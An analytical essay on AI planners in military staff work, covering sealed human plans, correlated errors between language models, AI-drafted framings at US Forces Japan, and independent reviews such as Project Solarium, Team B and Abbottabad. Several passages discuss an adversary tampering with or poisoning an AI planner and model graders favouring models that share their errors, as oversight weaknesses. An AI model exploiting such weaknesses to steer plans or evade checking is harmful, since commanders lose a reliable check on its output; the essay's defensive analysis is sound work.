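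The sealed version is worth keeping even after the officers have revised it. Suppose that in the river example one of them remembers the flood, so the sealed plan brings fuel across by ferry. The staff then sees the AI planner's options, which rate the bridge for loaded trucks, and drops the ferry as wasted effort. The revised plan shares the machine's error, although the original did not. A commander who sees only the revised plan has no reason to doubt the bridge. If he also sees that the sealed plan used a ferry, he can send an engineer to inspect the bridge.

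The record would also let a headquarters measure the trade-off itself. After an exercise, umpires could count how many revisions corrected a human mistake and how many introduced one of the machine's. If nearly all the revisions were improvements, the staff could accept the machine's suggestions more readily. If many removed something like the ferry, the commander should give more weight to the sealed version.

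Writing first takes time, although the radiologists spent about three minutes per image with or without the extra step. That result may not apply to planning, which takes hours. If time is short, officers could seal half a page with their main constraints, the assumption that worries them most and a sketch of the scheme before they see the machine's answer. Even a short list would give them something to compare with that answer, and the July team may have had nothing of the kind.

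Training could reduce the harm further. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to make AI models fail in exercises before relying on them in operations. Exercise staff could plant errors in some of the machine's plans and leave others sound, because officers who saw only flawed plans would just learn to reject the machine. Telling the officers afterwards which plans had errors would give them something like the feedback that helped Shaw and Nave's participants.

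### What a seal leaves in place

Sealing removes one cause of dependence, the officers' exposure to the machine's answer, but it doesn't change the inputs that both planners share. If the ferry officer had never heard of the flood, the sealed plan would also have used the bridge. Sealing would not have added Taiwan to the scenario that the War College strategists worked from.

The seal also has to cover the mission analysis, or the officers will start from the AI's list of constraints, as they did at Fort Polk. Sealing only the plan that follows may even make the commander more confident in a mistake. If the two plans agree after being kept apart, they will seem to confirm each other, even though both may have repeated the same line from one database.

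Information can also leak from the staff to the planner. If officers type their sealed plan into one of the operational systems that Agent Network scans, an AI planner could read it and produce an option that resembles it. The commander would then see the two agree, but the agreement would mean very little. Officers can avoid this by writing their plan on paper or on a computer that the planner cannot read.

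Sealing the officers' first version before they see the AI planner's options gives limited protection if someone has tampered with the planner. The record shows how the plan changed afterwards. One suspicious revision proves little, but if the planner's output pushed plans towards the same road or the same delay in exercise after exercise, the pattern might show up in the records. If the planner also chose which documents the officers could read, it would have influenced the sealed version too.

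### Officers who have used the tool for months

An officer who has read hundreds of machine-made plans might write one like them without seeing the machine's answer to the current problem. He might expect three options, phase an operation the way the software does, and worry about the risks it usually lists. His sealed plan would then be less independent than it looked. This is conjecture. Shaw and Nave include the idea in their theory as one way repeated exposure could reshape intuition, but they had participants use the chatbot in a single session and leave the effects of long use to later research.

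Most of the related evidence concerns loss of skill. Augier and Porchia, in *AI in Military Education*, worry that officers will let AI think for them, and cite civilian studies in which people who wrote with it engaged less and students who learned with it remembered less. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) warns that independent reasoning may weaken through disuse but offers no data. Wilcox and Metcalf predict the same for planners, also without data.

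An officer who is out of practice will probably write a worse alternative to the machine's plan, but his mistakes won't necessarily be the same as the machine's. If he has absorbed the machine's patterns, he may write a polished alternative with the same gaps, and a commander would find those much harder to notice. Studies that measure only how well people perform without AI can miss this second effect.

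Experience with a tool might also make people more critical of it. DVIDS's *More than a buzzword*, an Army news story, describes a one-day exercise at the Command and General Staff College in which 32 students tested courses of action in an AI-enabled wargame. They completed nine turns, compared with about two in a day of the usual dice-driven game. The story credits the AI with exposing blind spots in their plans. Captain Regina Ebell, who helped build the tool, said she most valued learning not to accept the first answer. The story reports no comparison group, and someone who builds a tool probably learns more about its faults than someone who only uses it.

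A headquarters could use an exercise to test how regular use of an AI planner affects the plans officers write on their own. It would give the same problem to officers who have used the planner for months and to others who have not, matched by rank and specialty, and have each write a sealed plan. It would run the planner separately and count the omissions each officer's plan shared with the planner's. If the regular users' plans shared more omissions with the planner's but didn't contain more mistakes overall, those officers had probably picked up the machine's patterns. Officers with no experience of such tools will become harder to find as Maven and similar systems spread.

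## US Forces Japan: using AI to produce competing framings

Unlike the War College team, which took the AI's first answer, planners at US Forces Japan, the American headquarters in that country, had language models write several accounts of the problem they faced. The planners looked for where each account failed and recommended none of them. Their work is the strongest case so far for the view that AI widens a staff's choices, because the models varied the framing of the problem as well as the plans that would follow from it. Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner on the staff, describes the work in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (2026).

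### Several drafts, each with a different flaw

The command needed to define its roles for a campaign plan. It has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, often at once. These duties come from different authorities and have different measures of success. On classified networks, the planners used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model through Maven. They also tried Ask Sage, a service that offers models from several companies, including OpenAI.

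The models kept producing framings that sorted the tasks neatly and read convincingly. Each one failed in a different place, usually because it subordinated one role to another. A framing built around combat readiness, for example, might reduce diplomacy to securing training areas. After studying these failures, the planners advised the commander to accept three separate roles, each with its own missions and functions. This was untidy, but it let the commander set priorities within each role without forcing all three into one hierarchy.

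This was possible because drafting with AI took little labour. When a coherent framing takes a lot of work, a staff can finish only a few, and it has a reason to defend the one it has worked on. If that framing fails, nobody can easily tell whether the idea was wrong or the staff wrote it up badly. The planners in Japan could get a competent version of each idea, discard the weak ones early and compare the rest. Several competent attempts that fail in different places are decent evidence that no single framing fits the problem.

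Denzel also says quick reframing exposes plans that "only appear distinct". Two options can have different phases, names and arrows on the map and still make the same choice about what matters most. If software can write a respectable case for any plan, planners have less reason to be impressed by polish and can look for that underlying choice. But the software also makes it easy to produce plans that differ only on the surface. Denzel has seen staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as a substitute for a decision. He wants planners to show the commander each framing and where it fails.

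He describes live planning first-hand, which makes his account more valuable than another classroom exercise. However, he doesn't count the framings or describe a comparison team that worked without AI. Experienced planners who knew the command well might have arrived at three roles anyway, perhaps after a longer argument.

### What the framings had in common

The framings all wrongly assumed that a single logic could organise the whole command. They were probably independent in their other failures, so one may have covered diplomacy well where another neglected it. Doctrine encourages the shared assumption, as Denzel says, and models will apply doctrine cleanly even where it doesn't fit reality. The prompts may have encouraged it too, if they asked for one framing at a time. Denzel doesn't quote the prompts or list the source documents, but the documents were presumably much the same, since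 every framing described the same mission. He also doesn't report that any model proposed the answer the planners chose.

The human planners also identified where each framing failed, because they knew what the command did and could see when a framing distorted part of it. If the command also had a duty that no document mentioned and no planner had ever performed, such as sheltering foreign civilians in a regional crisis, no framing would have included it. The planners would not have noticed the omission, even after reading a hundred more drafts.

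Denzel doesn't say whether Claude's framings failed in different places from those of the other companies' models. That comparison would have been useful to any headquarters considering a second model.

### When the rival team uses a second model

A staff short of time may write its rival option with help from a different company's model, which is easy on GenAI.mil because it offers models from three vendors. Which models a staff can choose from depends partly on politics. In early March 2026, soon after Denzel's article appeared, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to Monocle's *Balancing ethics and efficiency*. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, an opinion piece, says the company's products were then removed from national security systems.

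The rival option then depends on two AI systems as well as on the officers. It is a weaker check if the second model tends to make the same mistakes as the AI planner.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this with multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

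| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

Two brands may share the same underlying model. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

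### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Good models agree often simply because they are usually right, so raw agreement is misleading. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain how to correct for this. Suppose two models are each right on 90 per cent of questions and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 1 per cent, so they have the same result on 82 per cent by chance. A measure called error consistency expresses how far the observed agreement exceeds this, as a share of the most it could:

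k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

An invented pair of examples shows why the correction matters. Both pairs of models have the same result on 85 per cent of questions.

| | Each model right on 90% | Each model right on 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected agreement | 82% | 52% |
| k | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Second fails where the first has failed | 25% | 81% |

The two models in the more accurate pair are only slightly more alike than they would be by chance. In the less accurate pair, using one model protects very little against the other's mistakes.

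Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident each model was. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, keeps the formula but changes both inputs. Observed agreement becomes the chance that the models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to the probabilities it assigned. For questions with m options, expected agreement becomes

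ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (m − 1),

where a and b are the average probabilities the two models gave to the right answer. The second term is the chance that two independent models land on the same wrong option. A score of zero means that the models are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy.

### Whether stronger models err more alike

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. On both sets of questions, CAPA rose with accuracy, so the more capable models made more similar mistakes even after the correction.

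Kim and colleagues found the same tendency. On Helm, their regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for two average models. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On HuggingFace, it added 7 points, while the same increase in accuracy added 5. A headquarters that buys the two best models may therefore get less variety than it expects.

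Goel and colleagues doubt that strong models make similar mistakes mainly because they fail only on hard questions, where everyone tends to go wrong. They found that similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions. The trend toward similarity was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Kuai and colleagues, cited in *Three Ceilings* (2026), attribute the similarity to shared training text, similar alignment methods, and distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output.

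Mistakes in the answer key could also make models seem to share errors, because every model that knew the right answer would be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked the answer key for a test in which models estimated quantities. It flagged 5.5 per cent of the answers as doubtful, and removing them changed the models' average shared error by only about 5 per cent.

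Goel's and Kim's models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not hold for current ones. Later studies still find considerable overlap, but they disagree about how much using models from different companies reduces it. Among 17 models that read both images and text, *Hidden Clones* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 between them. It calculated that the 17 models together were statistically equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. The study of estimates found no clear difference in overlap between models from the same family and models from different families.

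Forecasting is closer to a planner's work than an exam is. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions about real events, taken from the forecasting site Metaculus. He defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between models. His conclusion that they work as a single oracle with some noise is too strong, because the models' errors on each question all subtract the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception.

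Spiro also compared the models' biases with those of human forecasters across five subject areas. The two patterns were already similar on questions that closed before ChatGPT appeared (r = 0.87). Five data points are very little evidence, but they suggest that models may have learned some of their biases from human writing. If so, the officers may have the same biases before they use either model.

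### Many answers to an open question

A multiple-choice test can't show whether models produce the same ideas without a list of options. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They scored the answers for similarity much as Doshi and Hauser did with stories. Two models' answers to the same request were on average 71 to 82 per cent similar, depending on the pair of models, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for answers paired at random across all the requests. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not give true diversity.

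Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request will look alike even when their ideas differ, because the answers share a topic, a vocabulary and a format. When they paired answers that expressed different ideas about the same request, the typical similarity was 70 to 72 per cent. Jiang's comparison with unrelated requests therefore exaggerates the convergence, and the current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that this comparison is not a matched baseline. Some of the effect remains, since Jiang's pairs scored above 80 per cent two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

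Counting ideas gives a clearer picture than similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 models write 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river. The rest used a variety of less common comparisons, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be repeating a human habit. A human control group would settle this, but the researchers suspected that AI had written most of the submissions in their small pilot. Wenger and Kenett, whom Kim and colleagues cite, did compare models with people, and found that models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

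Schaeffer and colleagues also tried five rewordings of the request. In one, they told the models to consider what most language models would write and then take a different approach. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers that could be classified. But the effective number of ideas, a count that gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could easily be due to chance. A staff that asks a second model for an unconventional plan might see the obvious plan less often but still get few new ones.

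### Knowing which model to believe

Using two models can help even if they share many errors, provided one is sometimes right when the other is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that any method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions, where β is the share of questions on which all the models are wrong.

β can't be calculated from pairwise correlations once there are three or more models. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time. If their errors are fully independent, all three fail together on one question in eight. Now suppose the first two are independent and the third fails exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Any two of the three still look independent, because they fail together on one question in four. But the third fails whenever the first two do, so all three also fail together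 on one question in four.

Chen found a gap of this kind across 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed the same 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, compared with about 2.3 per cent expected from the pairwise correlations. The observed figure rests on just 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without printed options, all the models tested failed the same 12.7 per cent. Without options, a model can't be right by guessing among four letters, and planners don't get printed options either.

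The case for several models looks better on another of Chen's tests, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. The best of 15 models was right on 85 per cent, and at least one was right on 97 per cent. When the best model failed, some other model usually had the answer, but it is hard to know which one. On an easier set of questions, Chen tried four automatic ways of choosing a model for each question, and none clearly beat always using the best one. Voting did worse than the best model on the Colombian law test. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 per cent and at least one was right on 98.4 per cent.

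A second model may also be an unreliable judge of the first. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers without an answer key, and each grader favoured models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the version of the test with an answer key. If a rival team asks a second AI whether the planner's option is sound, the second AI may approve an error that both models make.

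The commander has an advantage over Chen's software because his staff can investigate when two models disagree, such as over the bridge and the ferry, without guessing which model is better. If both models recommend the bridge, there is no disagreement to prompt the staff to investigate.

### The argument over a common model

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that common AI architectures narrow the range of thinking across a force, an effect they call algorithmic monoculture. Commanders need varied ways of thinking to recognise deception and surprise, and officers who rely on the same model may all overlook what it can't detect.

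One reply is that a force can use several models, with different data and instructions, and that several still do better than one. Some evidence supports this. Chen found that a varied group of models did better than repeated answers from one model of similar quality, and Nogueira and colleagues found much the same for programs. But Chen's combined systems rarely beat the best single model.

Officers may ignore or correct a model's output, so similar models do not by themselves show that a force thinks alike. Spiro looked for a similar effect among forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared. After allowing for the crowd's movement towards the truth, he found no significant shift towards the models' answers, and the crowd's predictions did not become less varied. However, the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one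 it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models. The result therefore does not settle whether similar models make military staffs think alike.

To support their claim, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat would need to show that staffs using one common model miss the same things more often than staffs working without it. An exercise could plant a deception and count how many staffs fall for it. The comparison staffs should have the usual military education, because officers from one college already think alike to some extent. If the comparison staffs missed the deception just as often, the common model would not have narrowed the staffs' thinking.

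Those who favour using several models have to show that a second model reveals omissions the best single model would miss, and that officers can recognise the better answer. They would also have to show how much each part of their proposal contributes. Different instructions have achieved little so far, both for Nogueira's programs and for Schaeffer's metaphors. Giving each model different data may achieve much more, but the studies here can't show this because they gave every model the same questions.

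An exercise could test this by giving the rival team either the AI planner's model or a second one, and either the planner's documents or a separate set, which makes four arrangements. In each, umpires would count the planted omissions that both the AI planner and the rival team missed. If the separate documents were the main reason for fewer shared misses, the headquarters could keep one good model and spend its effort on finding other information. In the river case, an older model would avoid the bridge if it had the flood report and used it, while the newest model might not if it had only the database.

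### Choosing and using a second model

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing a rival team's model. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proposes selecting a group of models by both how well each one performs and how their errors correlate. A headquarters could run several models on old exercises, list what each missed, and choose a capable one whose omissions differ from the AI planner's. It would have to repeat the comparison after a major update, because developers can change a model without changing its name.

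A rival team would do better to use the method from Japan than to ask for one finished plan. The officers could first write their own account of the problem, then ask the second model for several others and look for where each fails. They should ask for framings that combine incompatible roles or reject the stated problem, because the models' framings in Japan seem to have rested on the assumption that one logic had to govern everything. The officers still have to know enough about the operation to recognise a failure.

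A second company's model also helps protect against tampering. If an enemy has altered the AI planner to favour a particular road, that change would not affect a model built elsewhere, even if the two models share many ordinary mistakes. The second model does not provide this protection if the enemy has planted false reports in documents that both models read, or in text that both companies used for training.

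## Separate people and separate questions: Project Solarium, Team B and Abbottabad

Three American cases from long before AI planners existed show what the government gained by seeking independent second opinions. It changed the people or the question, while everyone read much the same intelligence. In 1953 President Eisenhower had three teams each argue for a different strategy towards the Soviet Union. In 1976 a panel of outsiders, chosen because they took a harder view of the Soviet Union, reread the evidence on its forces. In 2011 fresh analysts reviewed the case that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan.

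### Three strategies towards the Soviet Union

Eisenhower's Project Solarium began with an argument in the White House solarium on 8 May 1953. His Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, thought time was working against the United States, and Eisenhower disagreed. *Solarium at 70* (Hudson, 2023) recounts that the president called for a study of the alternatives instead of deciding on the spot. *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary* (Lay, 1953) summarises what the project's teams had to argue and what they proposed.

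| Team and leader | Assigned policy | Main proposals | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, George Kennan | Build up Western strength and exploit Soviet weaknesses, without much more risk of general war | Negotiate German reunification, rearm West Germany, concentrate aid on the stronger allies | About $40 billion, perhaps more |
| B, James McCormack | Draw a line around the Soviet bloc and treat any military advance across it as the start of general war | Put the line on the bloc's existing borders and announce it, ideally through Congress | Stable, but no lower than at present |
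| C, Richard Conolly | Disrupt and weaken the bloc, accepting greater risks | Expand covert operations, blockade China, press for early victories | $60 billion at first, under $45 billion by 1958 |

Team A's instructions also had it assume that time could work in the West's favour.

In *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State*, Eisenhower asked for highly qualified people on loan for about six weeks. An attached plan matched expertise to the questions. Team B was to include people who could judge America's capacity for general war, and Team C was to have experience of "subversive planning". Eisenhower approved the proposed names, though some never served. Andrew Goodpaster, an army officer on Team C, later recalled that the president had picked individuals by name and explained why. Each team ended up with seven members, including at least one specialist on Russia.

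The teams worked in the same building from much the same information. Under the plan, six bodies, including the CIA, the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would brief every team. The teams shared advisers on logistics and costs, and could question government experts, who would be told only that the War College needed them. The teams' work was not kept separate, and the plan called for frequent joint sessions where they would exchange ideas.

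They reported directly to the president and his National Security Council on 16 July. Cutler's *Memorandum for the Record by the Special Assistant to the President* set out a schedule that gave each team two hours and kept all questions until the end, because Eisenhower wanted as much time for them as possible. The president also suggested that the teams go over their presentations together beforehand to avoid duplication. This saved him time but gave the teams another chance to become more alike.

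### What the separate questions added

After the briefings, Eisenhower said the similarities mattered more than the differences, and asked the teams to combine the best features of their proposals into one policy. They refused. The minutes of the National Security Council (1953) record that Teams A and C in particular disagreed about what the Russians intended, and thought any compromise would be watered down. Eisenhower seemed "very put out". Council staff summarised the three reports, had team members check the summaries and passed the work to the council's Planning Board.

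Much of the value came from the questions the teams could ask one another. Team C held that the Soviet Union would not fall apart by itself but could be "shaken apart". Team A asked what would replace the Soviet government if the West won, since it saw no Russian group that could form a democratic one. A staff that had worked only on ways to weaken the Soviet bloc might never have asked that question.

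The disagreement about time is weaker evidence. Team A argued that time favoured the West partly because it had been assigned that position, so a president who counted the teams on each side would have been counting the positions he had assigned. The teams' departures from their instructions are more informative. Team B looked for a smaller defensive line that would protect only the most vital areas and could not find a satisfactory one. Team C rejected the idea, popular among hawks, that the United States faced a single year of maximum danger.

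All three teams agreed that the economy could support the defence effort they thought necessary, while Treasury Secretary George Humphrey wanted large cuts. The teams' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they shared a costing adviser and had discussed their work together. Economists served on the teams, but the minutes list the Treasury's representative separately from the team members. He might have challenged this conclusion if he had spent six weeks on a team.

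All the teams had some blind spots in common. The historian Michael Gallagher, whom Hudson cites, found that the intelligence was incomplete and that the teams' experts filled the gaps with speculation. Another historian, Melvyn Leffler, noted that no team examined a relaxation of tensions with Moscow, although Stalin had died that March. The organisers had also considered a fourth team to study preventive war, but quietly dropped it. An AI planner that drafted the alternative problem statements for a staff's rival teams could limit all of them in the same way.

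Historians disagree about how much of Project Solarium entered policy. NSC 162/2, the security policy that the National Security Council (1953) adopted on 29 October, lists the Solarium summaries among its references. William Pickett found elements of all three teams' reports in a July draft concept, including Team B's public warning and a limited version of Team C's aggressive actions. Robert Bowie, who directed policy planning at the State Department, said the project produced no policy directly and was only one of several contributions.

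Richard Immerman goes further and argues that Eisenhower "stacked the deck". In his account, Eisenhower made sure Kennan led Team A because he already favoured a version of Kennan's policy, and put Goodpaster on Team C to restrain it. Hudson calls Immerman's evidence circumstantial, though Goodpaster gave the same explanation for his own appointment. If Immerman is right, Solarium was better at making officials understand the president's view than at testing it.

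### Assigned opponents and sincere ones

Solarium assigned people positions that some of them may not have believed. Kennan believed in his team's policy, containment, since he had devised it. Goodpaster apparently had doubts about his. Psychologists have tested whether believing the position matters by comparing devil's advocates, who are assigned to argue against a group, with people who really disagree.

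Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of an assigned devil's advocate. In one version, the group knew that the advocate privately held the view he defended. Even so, the sincere dissenter prompted the others to think of more and better solutions than any of the three advocates did. *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, a companion study from the same year, suggests one reason. People who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for what they already believed. They may treat an assigned objection as an exercise and feel more secure once they have answered it.

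In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002), groups of managers and other employees decided a business case and could then ask for more information about it. Groups whose members all agreed mostly wanted material that supported their choice. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, though the advocate helped somewhat. This may be the most useful of these findings for a planning staff, because a staff that looks only for supporting information will not send an engineer to inspect a bridge it already trusts.

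An assigned critic is less useful than one who believes the objection, but still better than none. Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that groups made better decisions with a devil's advocate than when they relied on an expert's recommendation alone.

A dissenter can be useful even when wrong. In a 2006 study by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, three-person groups had to choose the best job candidate, and each member held different pieces of the information needed. Groups that began by disagreeing found the best candidate more often than groups that began by agreeing on a poor one, even when nobody had initially favoured the best candidate. Arguing made them share what they knew. In the river example, a mistaken plan for a southern crossing could still prompt an officer to mention the flood, but only if someone in the room had heard of it.

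Most of these experiments used short discussions among people with no stake in the outcome, and they counted ideas or correct choices without measuring whether the dissenter shared the group's mistakes. They also predate language models, so they don't show how officers would react to an AI planner criticising its own plan. The planner would object only because it was assigned to, and officers might dismiss its objections for that reason.

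### Team B: outsiders chosen for their view

The experiments favour sincere opponents, and the US government recruited some in 1976. Critics such as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter had accused the intelligence agencies of repeatedly underestimating how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. According to a publisher's description on Biblio, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a body of outside advisers, proposed in August 1975 that outsiders produce a competing estimate from the same data as the official estimators, who became known as Team A.

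George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, authorised three outside panels. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* lists their subjects as the accuracy of Soviet missiles, the ability of Soviet air defences to stop American bombers, and Soviet strategic objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the last panel, which became the famous one. Its members included Paul Nitze, whom Eisenhower had apparently kept off Solarium's Team A.

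CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) shows that the outsiders had good access. They met on 18 August and were to have a complete library of material by the following Monday. They could ask for more documents and arrange to see government staff. Their report, CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), is dated December.

The panel changed the question as well as the people. It charged that the agencies consistently underestimated what the Soviet leaders were trying to achieve. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which is sympathetic to Team B, lists rivalry between agencies and the habit of studying each Soviet weapons programme separately among the causes of poor estimates. An analyst who counts missiles and another who counts bombers may both be accurate and still miss the purpose of the two programmes.

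This criticism found some support even inside the government. CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, an assessment in the agency's files, calls the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic". But it concedes that the panel's central theme was "close to the mark", because the agencies put too little effort into understanding the thinking behind Soviet military policy.

Team B's predictions did worse. Anne Cahn compared them with the later record in a 1993 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235. The panel also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that this absence might mean the system already existed, an argument that no fact could have counted against.

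The official estimates also erred towards alarm. An internal CIA review in 1989 found that every major forecast between 1974 and 1986 had overestimated how fast Moscow would modernise its strategic forces. Team A and Team B disagreed loudly about Soviet aims, but neither was likely to reveal the other's mistake about the pace of modernisation. A third panel of people who thought the official estimate too alarming might have done so. Pipes defended Team B's membership by saying there was no point in commissioning another optimistic view, which made sense only if the official view was optimistic.

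### When disagreement is certain in advance

Critics focused on how the government had picked the panel. The arms-control official Paul Warnke, quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*, said that all its members had made careers of "viewing the Soviet menace with alarm". The historian Raymond Garthoff was not surprised that a panel with ominous assumptions reached ominous findings, according to Powerbase's *Team B*. Both men opposed the panel's politics, but their objection applies to a panel of any leaning.

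Suppose a president thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the official estimate of a threat is too low. He asks a panel, and it says the estimate is too low. How far he should change his mind depends on how often the panel would have said so anyway. If it says "too low" with probability *h* when the estimate is too low and *f* when it isn't, his new belief should be

0.3*h* / (0.3*h* + 0.7*f*).

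The figures below are invented.

| | Panel chosen for its harder view | Panel with no leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Says "too low" when the estimate is too low (*h*) | 95% | 70% |
| Says "too low" when it isn't (*f*) | 85% | 20% |
| President's belief after hearing "too low" | 32% | 60% |
| Estimate is too low and the panel misses it | 1.5% | 9% |

The hard-line panel's verdict shifts the president's estimate by only two points, because he could have predicted it. But the panel does better in the last row, because it rarely overlooks an underestimate, so it and the official estimators seldom miss a threat together. By the joint-failure measure from the programming experiments, the panel is an excellent complement to the official estimators, though its verdict barely helps the president decide which of them to believe.

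Independence therefore isn't enough. A rival whose errors are unrelated to the AI planner's is still useless as a check unless its views respond to the evidence. If an officer has standing orders to oppose the planner, the commander learns nothing from his objection until he hears the reasons for it. Those reasons may still be good. The commander can check a claim about the bridge on its merits, whatever the leaning of the person who made it, and Team B's complaint that weapons programmes were assessed in isolation was worth hearing even though its bomber forecast was wrong.

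Choosing members from only one side can also make people less willing to listen to a good argument. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* (2022) cites the political scientist Joshua Rovner's view that the exercise eventually lost its benefits because its membership was politicised. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) did not settle the dispute, since several senators attached separate views to it.

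### Abbottabad: fresh readers of an old file

In 2010 the CIA followed a man it believed to be bin Laden's courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad. The residents burned their rubbish and had no telephone or internet connection. A tall man walked in the garden but never left the grounds, and no photograph showed his face. By April 2011 President Obama had to decide, without knowing who the tall man was, whether to order a raid in Pakistan.

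Peter Bergen describes the late review in *Manhunt* (2012). Michael Leiter, who directed the National Counterterrorism Center, wanted people from outside the original team to test the case before the president decided. In the last days of April, a small group of analysts went through the evidence and considered other explanations, such as that the courier had found a new employer or that bin Laden's family was living there without him. The reviewers thought bin Laden's presence was the best explanation, but some were much less sure of it than the original team. Leiter told Obama that their estimates went as low as 40 per cent, but that even this was far better than anything the government had had for ten years.

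Other estimates were higher. Mark Bowden reports in *The Finish* (2012) that the CIA's lead analyst on the case was 95 per cent sure and many others were at about 80 per cent. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, was at 60 per cent. When Obama asked why the figures differed so much, Morell answered that everyone had the same information and the differences came from experience. Analysts who had spent recent years successfully tracking terrorists were more confident than those who remembered the agency's mistake about Iraq's weapons.

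Obama concluded that the odds were about even and ordered the raid anyway. Bin Laden was there, but we can't tell from one outcome who had judged the evidence best.

### Information or noise

Whether the spread helped the president is still in dispute. He found the discussion confusing and said afterwards that the numbers had disguised uncertainty instead of giving him useful information. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015) disagree, arguing in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that a decision-maker can always reduce a range of probabilities to a single figure, and that a wide range is no reason to settle on 50 per cent. The simple average of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent is about 69 per cent.

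How to combine the figures depends on whether the analysts had separate evidence, a point Tetlock and Gardner make in *Superforecasting* (2015). Suppose two analysts start from even odds and each reaches 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. If each has seen different and unrelated evidence, the commander should multiply the odds:

4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent.

If both read the same file, the second estimate of 80 per cent adds little, and the combined estimate stays near 80. By Morell's account, the Abbottabad analysts were working from nearly the same evidence. Averaging their figures could cancel out individual optimism and caution, but it could not make up for the lack of a photograph.

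So part of the spread was noise that came from the analysts' careers rather than from evidence about the compound. The spread was still worth knowing about. If only the original team had reported, Obama would have heard a figure near the top of the range and might have thought it reflected the evidence alone. The reviewers showed him that competent people could read the same file and reach a far lower figure. Their estimates may have been lower because they had no attachment to the theory, or because they had spent days on material that the original team had studied for months. The published accounts don't let us separate these explanations.

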